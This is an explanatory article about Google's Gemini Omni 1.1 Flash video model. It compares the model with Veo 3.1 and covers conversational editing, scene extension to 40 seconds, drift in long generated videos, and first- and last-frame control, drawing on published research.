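# Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash, Google's video generation model of August 2026

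## Google's video models before August 2026

On August 27, 2026, Google released Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash, an AI model that makes and edits short videos with sound from text, images and other videos. In its announcement that day, *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*, Google pitched the model to software developers as ready for professional use. Developers could call it from their programs through the Gemini API or try it on the Google AI Studio website. It replaced a two-month-old preview version that lacked several capabilities of Google's older video models.

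### Frames, pixels and tokens

A digital video is a series of still pictures, or frames, shown fast enough to look like movement. The August model outputs 24 frames a second, according to Google's specification page, *Gemini Omni Flash*, so a ten-second clip has 240 frames. Each frame is a grid of coloured dots, or pixels. A 360p frame has 360 rows of pixels, a 720p frame has 720, a 1080p frame has 1,080 and a 4K frame has about 2,160. In the usual wide format, a 720p row has 1,280 pixels, which makes 921,600 pixels in a frame and about 221 million in a ten-second clip. A 4K frame has nine times as many pixels as a 720p frame.

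A video model has to generate a colour for every one of those pixels from a prompt, the user's written request. Its developers train it on examples instead of programming in what each object looks like. They run a huge collection of videos and matching descriptions through a neural network, and repeatedly adjust the network's internal numbers, its parameters, so that its output for a description gets closer to real footage of that thing. The trained network can then produce plausible frames from a description of something nobody has filmed. One of Google's sample prompts asks for a marble rolling fast along a chain-reaction track. The prompt doesn't specify the light, the colour of the track or the sound of the marble, so the model fills these in from patterns in its training data.

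Keeping things consistent across frames is harder for a video model than producing good single frames. A model could produce 240 excellent pictures of a marble and still fail because the marble swells slightly between frames or the track gains a bend while it is out of view. Much of what follows about editing, references and longer scenes concerns this problem.

The same prompt can also give a different clip on each run, because the model makes some choices at random. With the Veo 3 models, a developer can set a "seed", a number that starts off the random choices. *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API*, Google's developer guide to the older models, says this only slightly improves the odds of getting the same video twice. People who use these tools therefore tend to make several versions and keep one.

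Before a model of this kind processes text or video, software usually cuts the input into tokens, small units that it converts into lists of numbers. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. In video, it can be a small patch of the picture over a few frames. Google measures and bills the use of its models in tokens, and a model can take only a limited number into account at once. For the August model this maximum, the context window, is 1,048,576 tokens. Users reach other limits first, such as the ten-second maximum for a video uploaded for editing.

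### Veo 3.1

Before Omni, Google's video models were called Veo. Veo 2 made silent clips, and Veo 3 added sound. *Introducing Veo 3.1 and new creative capabilities in the Gemini API* (Fortin, Cobo and Vernade, 2025) announced Veo 3.1 and a variant named Veo 3.1 Fast on October 15, 2025.

Veo 3.1 makes clips of 4, 6 or 8 seconds at 24 frames a second, all with a soundtrack. Users add dialogue by putting it in quotation marks in the prompt. In one of Google's examples, two hikers find claw marks on a tree. The prompt includes a line for each hiker and describes the sounds of snapping twigs, footsteps on damp earth and a lone bird. The model generates voices and noises to match the picture.

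Text prompts give imprecise control over a particular shot, and Fortin and colleagues presented several ways to guide Veo 3.1 with images. A user can supply up to three reference images, which show the model what a person, product or place looks like without fixing any frame of the video. A user can also supply the exact first and last frames, and the model generates the video between them. In Google's example, the first frame shows a ghostly woman on a rope swing, the last shows the same swing empty, and the prompt describes the fog thickening as she fades. Veo 3.1 can also lengthen a clip it has made, working from the clip's final second.

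Veo's maximum resolution was initially 1080p. Google added 4K on January 13, 2026, according to its Gemini API release notes. Both 1080p and 4K were available only for 8-second clips, and extended videos had to stay at 720p. Generating 4K video also took longer and cost more.

To generate a video with Veo, a developer's program sends a prompt to Google's server, which immediately returns an identifier for the job. The program then checks about every ten seconds whether the video is ready. According to Google's guide, the wait is at least 11 seconds and can reach 6 minutes at busy times. Google deletes the finished video after two days, but lengthening the video within that time restarts the two-day period.

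Veo 3.1 users could do little to change a finished clip. In Google's guide, the only use for an existing video as input is to extend it. Someone who wanted to change only the colour of a coat had to edit the prompt and generate a new clip, which might not get the coat right and could also change the woman wearing it and the street around her.

### Gemini Omni Flash, May 2026

Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, announced Gemini Omni on May 19, 2026, at I/O, the company's yearly developer conference. According to Axios' *Google unveils broad new push to put AI everywhere* (2026), Google designed Omni to translate between text, audio, images and video, but the initial release produced only video. Hassabis called the model a key step towards artificial general intelligence. Gemini is Google's main family of AI models, best known for its chatbot. The first Omni model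 was Gemini Omni Flash. Google uses the label "Flash" for models built for speed and low cost.

Until then, Google had used Veo for video and a separate system for images, as Hassabis explained in MediaPost's *Google I/O Reframes Gemini, Nods To New Model*. Omni was meant to combine the two with Gemini's general knowledge. Google DeepMind describes Omni on its product page as like Nano Banana, but for video. Nano Banana is the popular name for Google's image models, which let people edit a photograph by typing what they want changed.

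One of the two main differences from Veo for users was the mixture of inputs. Veo accepted text, still images and, for lengthening, its own videos. Prompts in Google's launch post, *Introducing Gemini Omni*, combine an image, a video and a piece of audio, each for a different purpose. One applies the swimming motion from a video of a whale to a still picture of a shiny fluid, so that the fluid moves like a whale but no whale appears. In another, a rough drawing serves "only as a guide for movement" in realistic footage. At first, the only audio that users could supply as a reference was a voice.

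The other difference was editing by conversation. A user can upload a phone video and type an instruction, or make a clip with Omni and then ask for changes one at a time. The launch post shows a real video of a person touching a mirror, which Omni edited so that the mirror ripples like liquid and the person's arm turns into reflective material.

Google also claimed that Omni benefits from Gemini's knowledge of history, science and physics. Its main example is a prompt for an alphabet video that shows 26 objects, one for each letter, for roughly 9 frames each, with the letter on a slip of paper in the corner. At exactly 9 frames each and 24 frames per second, the objects take up 234 frames, or 9.75 seconds, which leaves six frames of a ten-second clip for the closing slip that reads "THE END". To satisfy the prompt, a model needs an object for every letter, the right order, legible handwriting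 and steady timing. It is a good demonstration, but Google chose it, and it doesn't show how often the model succeeds.

eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts* (2026) reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, described Omni at a press briefing as part of a move from predicting text to simulating reality. However, Google has not described a separate physics engine inside Omni. If marbles roll convincingly in its videos, that is presumably because the training videos contained many rolling objects.

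Google first released Omni Flash to paying subscribers in the Gemini app and Google Flow, its video-making tool, and to users of YouTube Shorts and the YouTube Create app for free. It held back the ability to edit speech in existing videos to allow more time for testing. Google has since told Gemini app users that Omni will replace Veo there.

Omni clips were limited to ten seconds, only two more than Veo's longest. According to eWeek, Google said that the model could generate longer clips but that it had chosen the cap to make the tool easier to roll out to a broad consumer base. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026) likewise described the cap as a deployment decision, not a constraint of the model. This is plausible, since every extra second means another 24 frames to compute and a free feature on YouTube Shorts can attract a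 lot of requests. But Google has not published the computing cost of a clip, so outsiders cannot check how much of the cap is meant to save money. The explanation also fits developers less well, because they pay for each second of video and still got the same ten-second cap in June and again in August.

### One edit, step by step

In the Gemini app, a conversation about a video looks like any other chat, but the system has to connect each new message to the earlier video. Developers can make this connection with the Interactions API, a part of the Gemini API that Google launched in December 2025. According to Google's *Interactions API*, a program can continue a conversation either by resending all of it each time or by referring to an earlier exchange that Google has stored. The second method is much more convenient for video because it avoids uploading the same clip before every small change.

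Google's developer guide to Omni demonstrates this way of editing with the example of a violinist. The code in the late-August copy of the guide specifies the 1.1 model, but developers had been able to edit this way since June.

1. The program sends Google a request that contains the name of the model and a prompt, "A woman playing violin outdoors."
2. Google's server runs the model and returns an *interaction*. This is a record of the exchange, with the prompt, the finished video, a status and an ID, which is a string of characters. The program saves the video as an ordinary MP4 file and keeps the ID.
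3. The program sends a second request. The text is just "Make the violin invisible." In a field named `previous_interaction_id` the program puts the ID from step 2. It does not upload the video or repeat the description of the woman.
4. The server uses the ID to find the earlier exchange, and the model works from the first clip together with the new instruction. Back comes a second video, in which, if all has gone well, the same woman in the same place goes on bowing with nothing in her hands. The new interaction has an ID of its own, ready for the next instruction.

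Follow-up edits depend on Google's stored copy of the earlier exchange. A developer can turn storage off with `store=false`, which helps make requests faster, but follow-up edits then stop working. An edit leaves the first video intact under its own ID, so a developer who dislikes the result can presumably go back to it and try a different instruction.

It is less clear what happens to the parts of the picture that the instruction doesn't mention. *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes each instruction as revising the earlier clip instead of regenerating it. According to Google's guide, each turn produces a new video. Both can be loosely true, because the new video starts from the old one. But if the software copied the trees and the woman's dress and repainted only the violin, the trees and dress would stay the same through every edit.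 Google lists complete consistency through a series of edits among Omni's weak points, which suggests that the model generates at least some of the "unchanged" picture afresh.

Google's guide recommends short instructions for edits, ending with "Keep everything else the same", and warns that long descriptions can cause unrequested changes. One of its examples starts from a video of a person holding a phone. The discouraged prompt describes the phone, the hand and the background that should fill the gap. The recommended prompt is "Make the phone invisible", followed by the same closing sentence. In May, eWeek relayed a warning that edits need to be highly specific because a vague prompt may lead the model to over-edit. This is compatible with Google's advice, since a good instruction names exactly one change and leaves out any further description of the scene, which the model can treat as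 a request to alter it.

On its product page, Google DeepMind shows three successive edits to the clip of the violinist. The first moves her to the setting of a supplied image, the second hides the violin, and the third shifts the camera to look over her shoulder. To hide the violin, the model must fill a small patch of each frame with whatever would be behind it. Changing the camera angle is harder because the model must generate the back of her head, her hands from behind and the far side of the scene, which the first clip may not have shown, and all of it has to fit what the viewer has already seen. Three was also the most edits that developers could make in sequence when they got access in June.

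### What the model card discloses

A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model, how it was made and its limitations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (May 2026) gives little detail, even for a model card.

It has one sentence on architecture, in which Google describes Omni Flash as based on the transformer, with built-in support for text, image, video and audio inputs. The transformer is the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all chatbots use. Its central mechanism, attention, lets the network weigh every token against the others when it computes what a given token contributes. In text, this helps connect a pronoun with a name several sentences back. In a video, it can connect a face in the last second with the face in the first, and both with the words of the prompt.

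Google trained Omni Flash on audio, video, images and text. The audio and video had text captions at different levels of detail, so a single clip might have both a brief label and a long description, like the short and long prompts that people write. Software wrote some of the captions, and Google presents their variety as a safety measure that helps the model represent a wide range of concepts accurately. The company filtered the training videos for quality, safety and legal compliance. It also removed duplicates by meaning, which catches different recordings of much the same thing as well as identical files. Google trained the model on its own chips, called Tensor Processing Units.

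The card omits the parameter count, which is the usual measure of a model's size. It also omits the number of hours of video in the training set and the sources of that video, so a reader cannot tell whether the footage includes videos from YouTube, which Google owns. The card has no test results, which Google promised to provide when developers got access.

The card also doesn't explain how Omni generates a video, and the word "transformer" leaves several possibilities open. Many video generators use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it over many passes until a clip emerges. Others produce tokens one after another, as a chatbot produces words. Either design, or a mixture of the two, can use a transformer, and Google has not disclosed which one Omni uses. The Next Web noted at launch that Google had also not explained how Omni's architecture relates to Veo 3's. According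 to the card, Omni "combines Gemini's intelligence with our generative media models", which could describe a single new network or a Gemini model that passes instructions to a descendant of Veo. In Google's sample response from the Interactions API, an entry labelled "thought" appears between the prompt and the video, but this suggests only that some reasoning in text may come before the video.

In the model card, Google DeepMind lists complete consistency throughout edits, scenes with complex motion, and perfectly accurate text as remaining challenges for Omni Flash. Google had been more positive in its launch post, where it promised that characters stay consistent and that "the physics hold up", and showed an alphabet video built around 26 handwritten labels. The launch examples are best taken as results the model can produce, but doesn't produce every time.

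### The developer preview of June 30, 2026

Google released Omni Flash to developers on June 30, six weeks after consumers got it. It was available through the Gemini API, Google AI Studio and the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Google Cloud's service for businesses. Google labelled the release a preview, meaning that the model could change or be withdrawn at short notice. It cost the same per second of video as Veo 3.1 Fast. Under a schedule published two weeks earlier, Google was due to remove Veo 2 and Veo 3 from the Gemini API, also on June 30, and it recommended Veo 3.1 as the replacement.

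In *Start building with Nano Banana 2 Lite and Gemini Omni Flash*, Google suggested pairing Omni with a cheap new image model released alongside it. One demonstration app turns a selfie into a picture of the user at a famous landmark within seconds, and Omni animates the picture when the user clicks on it. Another redesigns a room from a photograph and then produces a short film of the result. Both apps need only one brief clip at a time, which suited the preview.

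The same post lists the model's limitations. Clips could last at most ten seconds, with longer ones "coming soon". Developers could not extend a scene (have the model continue from the end of an existing video) or upload audio as a reference. Characters did not always stay the same when the scene changed or the camera panned. This inconsistency matters most in the videos people would like to make, where one person might walk from a kitchen into a street and must be recognisable in both.

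Google listed a fault with video references, short clips that show the model what a person or an object looks like. The API accepted clips up to three seconds long, but the model did not process them correctly. A developer could therefore send a valid request with a clip of an actor, receive no error message, and pay for a video that did not use the clip properly. Uploading a video to edit it was a separate function, for which Google listed no such fault. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview* listed a limit of ten seconds for input videos and a maximum of three per prompt.

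Google's list omits two other gaps. The preview produced video only at 720p, according to Google's release notes, while Veo had offered 4K since January. Google's August notes present control over both the first and last frames of a shot as new to Omni, so developers could not yet use it in the preview, though Veo 3.1 had offered it from the start. The table compares the two models as of June 30.

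| | Veo 3.1 | Omni Flash preview |
|---|---|---|
| Clip length | 4, 6 or 8 seconds | 3 to 10 seconds |
| Picture size | 720p, 1080p or 4K | 720p |
| Sound | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed first and last frames | Yes | No |
| Continuing an existing video | Yes, if Veo made it | No |
| Video as a reference | No | Accepted, but not processed correctly |
| Editing a clip by instruction | No | Yes, up to three edits in a row |

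Developers could not easily combine the two models to make longer videos. In the Gemini API, Veo extends only videos that Veo has made, so a developer could not use it to lengthen a clip they had generated with Omni and then edited. The workaround was to extract the last frame of the Omni clip, give it to Veo as a starting image and join the two videos in an editing program. Veo would then have only a still image to work from, with no information about how anything in it had been moving or what the people in it sounded like.

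## Extending a scene to 40 seconds

Unlike the June preview, Omni 1.1 Flash can lengthen a video without using Veo. Google calls this feature scene extension. It can extend a ten-second clip to 40 seconds, adding up to ten seconds at a time.

### How an extension works

A developer can extend a video that Omni has already made or one that they upload. For an Omni video, the program sends the ID of the earlier interaction, as it would for an edit, along with a prompt that can be as short as "Continue the scene." According to Google's developer guide, the model uses the last ten seconds of the video as context and generates a new segment of 3 to 10 seconds, which goes on the end. The developer can keep extending the video until it reaches 40 seconds.

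A request to extend a video looks much like a request to edit it because both contain an ID and a line of text. Omni normally distinguishes them by the wording. If it chooses the wrong one, the developer can set the `task` field to `extend`, but Google recommends trying a clearer prompt first because the field strictly constrains the model.

The model also changes some of the original video's final frames to smooth the transition into the new footage. Without this, viewers might notice a small jump in position, speed or brightness where the two meet. Google doesn't specify how many frames change. A developer who joins the new footage to an untouched copy of the original may bring the jump back.

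The prior footage includes the soundtrack, so the model can continue music or a voice as well as the picture. Google recommends describing the sound in the prompt, especially if it should change, and gives the example "The music continues into the chorus". In one demonstration from Google's launch post, two men are talking about a harbour. In one extension, the man in a blue sweater asks, "Did your father go out on the boat too?", and in the next, the other man continues his story as the music swells. The model needs to match his voice from earlier in the conversation. If he had been silent for the previous ten seconds, the prior footage wouldn't include his voice, and the model would presumably have to make up a new one.

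Times in a prompt count from the start of the new segment, not from the start of the video. If a developer extends a ten-second clip with the instruction "After 2s cut to a new scene with the same characters", the cut comes 12 seconds into the finished video. In the last extension of a 40-second video, the same instruction would put the cut at 32 seconds. Omni tends to break its videos into several shots unless the prompt asks for a single continuous one, so it helps to be explicit about cuts.

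Building a video in segments lets the developer check each one before going on. Suppose that half of all segments are good enough to keep (an invented figure, since Google has not published a success rate). A developer who generated four in a row without checking would get a good 40-second video one time in 16, and would generate about 64 segments on average to get one. Redoing each bad segment before going on would reduce that to about eight. The developer can also branch a story by generating two different continuations of the same clip.

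### Which seconds the model uses

The table shows what happens when a developer extends a ten-second clip three times, by ten seconds each time.

| Request | Prior footage | New footage | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original clip | None | 0–10 s | 10 s |
| First extension | 0–10 s | 10–20 s | 20 s |
| Second extension | 10–20 s | 20–30 s | 30 s |
| Third extension | 20–30 s | 30–40 s | 40 s |

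Suppose the original clip shows a red suitcase on a station platform, and the camera turns away from it for good at second 5. The first extension could bring the suitcase back accurately because the prior footage still includes it, but the second could not. The model generates the fourth and last segment from seconds 20 to 30, so if the prompt asks the camera to return to the suitcase, the model has to invent one.

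This is an inference from Google's description of the last ten seconds as the context. Google also stores the earlier turns of the conversation and might pass some of them to the model, such as the text of old prompts. The model would then have the words "red suitcase", but no record of the scuffed corner or the sticker on the lid.

A reference image can supply the suitcase's appearance. The developer could save a frame from second 5, upload it with the extension request and ask for the suitcase to reappear. Google's guide uses a reference image to add a new character who enters the scene and waves, and it recommends references for keeping extensions accurate. A single image shows an object from only one side, so the model would still have to generate the other sides without a reference.

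Shorter segments should also help a little. If the developer adds five seconds at a time, consecutive stretches of prior footage overlap, so most moments in the video inform two extensions instead of one. But reaching 40 seconds then takes six extensions instead of three, which doubles the number of joins where something can go wrong.

### Comparison with Veo 3.1

Veo 3.1 can make longer videos than Omni 1.1, though it uses less of the existing footage to generate each extension. It works from the final second, or 24 frames, while Omni 1.1 works from up to 240 frames. According to Google's Veo guide, the Gemini API allows up to 20 extensions of seven seconds each, so an eight-second clip can reach 148 seconds, nearly four times Omni's 40-second limit.

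One second of video can show which way a person is walking and how fast, but it often doesn't show everyone else in the room. Google acknowledged this in October 2025, when its *Introducing Veo 3.1 and advanced capabilities in Flow* recommended extension mostly for longer establishing shots, the wide views that show where a scene takes place. A slow view of a valley, for example, can run for a minute without anyone having to reappear.

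Veo has the same weakness with speech. According to Google's guide, it cannot properly continue a voice that is absent from the final second of a clip, so a pause at the end can lose the voice. With Omni 1.1, a speaker could presumably pause for several seconds and keep the same voice.

Omni also needs fewer extensions than Veo to reach a given length. Three extensions take a ten-second Omni clip to 40 seconds, while Veo needs five to pass 40 seconds, reaching 43. Google hasn't explained why it limits Omni to 40 seconds.

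### Rules and limits on Google's two platforms

In the Gemini API, an uploaded video must last ten seconds or less. A longer video can be extended only if Omni made it and the developer refers to it by its ID. Someone with a 25-second holiday video could upload only the last ten seconds and join the result to the first 15. This is more work, but it shouldn't make the extension worse, because the model uses only ten seconds in any case.

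The Agent Platform accepts an input of any length, according to Google Cloud's *Extend videos*. The model again uses up to the last ten seconds, and the server attaches the new segment to no more than the last 30 seconds of the input. If a developer extends a 60-second video by ten seconds, the output lasts 40 seconds. It lacks the first 30 seconds of the original, which the developer has to add back from their own copy. By repeating this, a developer could apparently extend a scene well beyond 40 seconds, because the platform's 40-second limit applies only to each returned file.

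Google Cloud's pages are inconsistent on this, however. *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* gives a maximum video length of ten seconds, which may apply only to other uses of video, such as editing, though the page doesn't say so. The higher limit comes from a page that also covers a later model, Omni 1.2 Flash. Google Cloud mentions reference images for extensions on the Agent Platform only for that later model, so the remedy for the lost suitcase may not have been available there with Omni 1.1.

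On the Agent Platform, Veo accepts an input of 1 to 30 seconds and adds seven seconds, for a maximum of 37, so its big advantage in length applies only to the Gemini API.

Omni can add footage only at the end of a video, not before the beginning or in the middle. Someone who wants a new opening has to make a separate clip that leads into the original, perhaps by using the original's first frame as the new clip's last frame.

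If someone is talking in an uploaded video, Google's guide rules out adding more dialogue in an extension. The developer can still extend the video by keeping the person silent or leaving dialogue out of the prompt. Characters in a video that Omni generated can keep talking if the developer extends it by its ID instead of uploading it as a file. Google gives no reason for the rule, but it makes it harder to fake speech by a real person. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, developers cannot extend uploaded videos at all.

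### Why extended videos drift

After the original clip, Omni continues footage that it generated itself. Suppose a woman's grey coat comes out slightly too dark in the second segment. The third segment starts from the darker coat, and nothing in the earlier footage marks the colour as a mistake. A model that continues the footage faithfully will keep the error and may add another. By the fourth segment, the coat could be black. Researchers call this gradual departure from the original *drift*.

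*Helios* (2026), a paper on a system for generating long videos, attributes drift to training the model on clean, real videos when it later has to continue its own imperfect output. The paper tracked colour and picture quality over time in normal and drifting videos. The drifting ones looked much like the normal ones at first, then changed sharply and stayed unstable. A video that looks fine after 20 seconds may therefore still drift before 40.

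Faces and objects drift, as colours do. *Custom Forcing* (2026) describes a method for generating video of a particular subject from reference images. The experiment scored how closely the subject resembled those images in 100 videos, each 30 seconds long. Without the method's correction for drift, the score fell from 0.61 to 0.44 over the 30 seconds, and the subject became more generic, as if a particular dog were turning into an average one. With the full method, the score stayed near 0.60. This suggests that reference images alone may not keep a character consistent, although Omni may handle them differently.

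The type of scene seems to matter too. *StableWorld* (2026) reports that videos from Self-Forcing, a research model, rarely collapsed when the scene changed often, but clearly did when the model stayed in one scene with little change. The evidence is only suggestive because it consists of example videos. If the pattern holds for Omni, a continuous 40-second shot is a harder test than four ten-second shots.

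Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Error Analyses of Auto-Regressive Video Diffusion Models*, studied diffusion models that build a long video in steps, each continuing from earlier output. The upper bound they derived for the error in a given segment grows in proportion to the number of steps before it. Each step can add new errors to those already in the earlier output.

They identified a separate problem, the memory bottleneck, which they define as I(Output; Past | Input). This is the information older footage contains about what should come next, beyond what is in the model's current input. Their example is a video in which the camera tilts up to the sky and then back down. If the input contains only sky, the model cannot recover the street below and generates a different one. For a simplified version of the problem, they proved that more training data cannot remove this error if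 the examples never show the distant past and the output together.

Google has not disclosed whether Omni uses diffusion, so the exact formulas may not apply to it. But both problems can still arise, because Omni continues a scene from a limited stretch of its own output.

### Whether more prior footage helps

Google claims in its launch post that ten seconds of prior footage gives "improved visual consistency and narrative adherence", but it has published no measurement to support this. A fair test would extend the same clips with the same model, once from the final second and once from the final ten seconds. Comparing Omni with Veo would not isolate the effect of the extra footage, because the models differ in other ways.

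Research on other models suggests that the claim is plausible, but also that the last second of video can be enough to fix much of what viewers notice at a join. *TinyHistory* (2025) describes a system that compresses a video's whole history into a compact summary. With the summary alone, the camera sometimes jumped between segments. Adding an overlap of about 0.75 seconds raised the score for scene consistency from 72.2 to 82.5. The stronger argument for using a longer stretch is that things that have left the picture may need to come back.

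Wang and colleagues tested this in DMLab, a simple 3D maze game. They trained versions of a model that could use the previous 16, 48 or 112 frames, then had them generate views of places that had appeared earlier. A view counted as a success if features such as the wall colours and the pictures on the walls were right. For places last shown 48 to 112 frames earlier, the 16-frame and 48-frame versions never succeeded, while the 112-frame version succeeded 23% of the time. For places shown within the last 16 frames, the longest history gave no advantage, with the 112-frame version succeeding 48% of the time and the 16-frame version 52%.

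More footage made recall possible, but far from reliable. Among versions that compressed their history, those that recalled more also lost picture quality faster. The researchers suggest that a model that draws more information from past frames also picks up more of their noise.

In *Recast the Past*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to what a filmmaker might want. They prepared 64 videos, each 15 seconds long, in which a person leaves the frame and stays out of it for at least the last five seconds. Each system then had to continue the video and bring the person back. An AI model rated how well the person's clothes matched, from 1 to 5.

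One system, FramePack-F1, kept the first frame and less than five seconds of recent footage. When the person was in that first frame, the clothes scored 3.95. When the person had walked in later, the score fell to 1.25, because none of the retained footage showed them. The researchers' own system, ReCam, could draw on all 15 seconds and scored 3.57 in those harder cases. Access to the footage was not enough on its own, since LingBot-World-2-Fast also had all 15 seconds and scored only 1.47.

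Ma and colleagues did not test Omni, but one of their sample prompts illustrates the effect of its ten-second limit. In the 15-second video, a man enters an empty scene, faces the camera until second 5, then turns and walks out by second 6.6. The final second shows only the empty scene. The last ten seconds begin just as he turns to leave, so a model with Omni's limit would get a brief view of his clothes and perhaps very little of his face.

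Giving an existing model more footage to work from can make its video worse. *Context Forcing* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between forgetting and drifting. A model with a short history loses track of people and places, but a longer history exposes it to more of its own mistakes. When the researchers extended the history of LongLive, a research model, from 3 to 5.25 seconds without retraining it, errors built up and the picture drifted. To address this, they trained a model to use more than 20 seconds of history, including flawed footage it had generated itself. Google's launch post and guide don't explain how the company prepared Omni 1.1 for its longer history.

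*What Helps Denoising Can Hurt Memory* (Jing, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) helps explain why older footage can both help and hurt. It studies models that generate video in short blocks, then store a processed version of each block for later blocks to use. The researchers varied which older footage one such model, LongLive, could use at each stage while making 48-second videos. Normally, the opening frames are available at both stages, and average colour saturation changed by about 5% between the early and late parts of a video. Withholding those frames during generation raised the change to about 26%, while withholding them only during storage lowered it to about 3%.

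They also varied the number of preceding blocks that LongLive used during storage in 60-second videos. The subject-consistency score rose from 86.21 with no blocks to 87.21 with one, barely changed with two, and fell to 86.93 with three. Their fix allows only one preceding block during storage and leaves generation unchanged. It raised the average quality score of all six models they tried, without retraining.

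## Fixing the first and last frames and using references

Unlike scene extension, first and last frame control, added to Omni in version 1.1, lets users choose how a shot ends. They supply two images and a prompt, and the model generates continuous video from one image to the other, filling in 238 frames for a ten-second clip. In its launch post, Google recommends the feature for complex camera moves, zooms and loops.

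### How a request gives each image a role

In the simplest kind of request, a program sends two images followed by a prompt. An example in Google's developer guide uses a green forest at sunrise and a snowy forest at night, with a prompt for a smooth transition between them. Nothing else in the request marks the images as the first and last frames. The guide's example of reference images has the same structure, with pictures of a cat and some yarn followed by the prompt "A cat playfully batting at a ball of yarn." Omni has to use the prompt's wording to treat the forests as the two ends of a shot and to put the cat and the yarn together in one scene.

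Developers can avoid this guesswork by putting tags in the prompt, in angle brackets.

| Tag | What the image or video does |
|---|---|
| `FIRST_FRAME` | The clip opens on this image |
| `LAST_FRAME` | The clip ends on this image |
| `IMAGE_REF_0`, `IMAGE_REF_1` and so on | Shows a person, object or style without fixing a frame |
| `VIDEO_REF_0`, `VIDEO_REF_1` and so on | Shows a person or object in a short video |

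The two frame tags can go in front of a prompt such as "a woman is walking". If a request has many files, a header at the start of the prompt can link each tag to a numbered file. The numbering is easy to get wrong because files are numbered from 1 and references from 0, so the file called Image1 may be `IMAGE_REF_0`.

Users can supply a first frame alone, but they can supply a last frame only with a first frame. *First and last frame control in Gemini Omni Flash 1.1*, a guide from Runware, which resells access to the model, explains that the model would have no starting point without a first frame. Generating a new lead-in to an existing video therefore requires a separate opening image.

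### From the drummer to the saxophonist

One of Google's examples moves from a drummer to a saxophonist. Going by the prompt, the first image is a low close-up of a drummer in a beige suit playing a red drum kit in a grand hall, and the last shows an older saxophonist and a ballet dancer in white under soft purple light. The prompt specifies a whip pan, a very fast sideways turn of the camera, and adds "One continuous shot, no jump cuts." Without that instruction, Omni might cut from one image to the other.

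The images fix what the performers look like and where they are at the start and end of the clip. The model has to invent how the drummer moves, how far away the saxophonist is and what the hall looks like in between. It also has to time the dancer's spin so that she reaches the pose in the last image just as the clip ends. The prompt doesn't mention sound, but the soundtrack should suit both the drums and the saxophone.

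The whip pan makes the task easier than it looks because viewers see mostly blur, which is also why film editors use whip pans to hide cuts. If the camera turns 90 degrees in half a second, the view shifts by about 7.5 degrees in each of the 12 frames. A slow pan between the same images would clearly show the part of the hall between them, including any pillars that bent or musicians who faded into view.

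Older interpolation software finds the same points in both pictures, estimates how they moved and shifts the pixels to match. This works well for nearly identical frames, but the drum kit may be missing from the last image and the saxophonist from the first. A change of viewpoint causes a similar problem, because halfway around a statue the camera sees a side that neither the front view nor the back view contains. When the content changes, as in the forest example, the model also has to choose what kind of event connects the two frames. Snow could fall on the green trees, or the camera could travel to a colder place.

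*Destination-Conditioned Adaptation with Semantic-Geometric Alignment for Generative Inbetweening* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many plausible paths can join the same two frames. The system it describes sometimes distorted objects or changed people's appearance in scenes with large viewpoint changes, several moving subjects and complex motion, all of which the drummer's shot has to some degree.

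Google's launch post also describes an app that moves the camera through the rooms of a home and "adds no furniture or details that don't exist". The post doesn't specify which images the app uses, but two photographs per shot couldn't guarantee that accuracy. If one shows the living room and the other the kitchen, the model has to generate whatever lies between them, so a buyer might see a doorway that the house doesn't have.

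### Loops and chains of shots

A clip that uses the same image for its first and last frames can loop without an obvious jump. In Google's other example, the camera zooms into a television screen that shows the same woman and scene as the beginning. When the screen fills the picture, the clip can start again, and the zoom seems never to end.

Matching first and last frames don't guarantee a smooth loop, though, because a still image doesn't record speed. If the camera is moving fast at the end but starts from rest, the clip will lurch each time it repeats. The sound may jump as well, since Google describes no way to match the end of the soundtrack to its beginning. A model can also produce a loop in which hardly anything moves, so it makes sense to describe the motion in the prompt.

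Frame control is another way to make longer videos. With five images, a developer could make four ten-second shots, using the last frame of each shot as the first frame of the next. Errors should build up less than in an extended scene because every shot starts from a supplied image. But movements and voices may not carry over between shots, just as they may not when a developer gives Veo the last frame of an Omni clip.

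### How a model can aim for a fixed ending

Google's launch post, its developer guide and Google DeepMind's May model card don't explain how Omni uses the two images. Research on other models describes several methods, mostly for diffusion models originally trained to generate video from a single starting image.

In one method, which needs no further training, the model generates one version of the video forwards from the first image and another backwards from the last, and the software merges them. According to *Motion Prior Distillation in Time Reversal Sampling for Generative Inbetweening* (2026), the two versions often clash because each follows the motion that its own image suggests. For example, if both images show a cyclist riding to the right, the version generated from the last image shows her riding further right, so she rides backwards when the software reverses it. *Adaptive Identity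 Anchoring* (2026) describes how naive merging produces back-and-forth motion, so the video reaches both images without moving coherently between them.

Another method puts both images into the model's input. *Wan* (2025), the technical report on Alibaba's open video model, describes an editing version that takes a prompt, a series of frames and a mask. The mask uses ones and zeros to mark what the model should change and what it should keep. For a shot with two fixed frames, the mask would mark the first and last frames to keep, and the model would generate everything between them. Wan's developers also trained it on a larger share of videos that change a lot from beginning to end, because users of this feature care most about smooth transitions.

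Chen, Cun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sci-Fi* that many such models give the last image too little influence because they have had far more training with a starting image than with an ending one. Their middle frames therefore tend to follow whatever would naturally come after the first image, and the motion or the objects become distorted on the way to the last. To correct this, *Sci-Fi* adds a small network called EF-Net, which turns the last image into separate guidance for each point in the clip.

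The researchers tested the method on 119 clips from DAVIS, a standard collection of real videos. The model generated each clip from only its first and last frames and a text description based on them. They scored the results by Fréchet Video Distance, which measures how much a set of generated videos differs statistically from real ones, so a lower score is better. The score was 422 without EF-Net and 382 with it. In a separate study, 32 people compared five methods on 30 pairs of images and chose the new method's video more than three-quarters of the time.

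Giving the last image more influence is not always enough to improve the video. Xu and colleagues increased its influence steadily from zero at the start of the clip to full strength at the end. On its own, this change worsened three of their four quality scores. When they also used another AI system during training to teach the model how real videos change from frame to frame, all four scores were better than the original model's. This was true for both of the systems they tried, each used alone.

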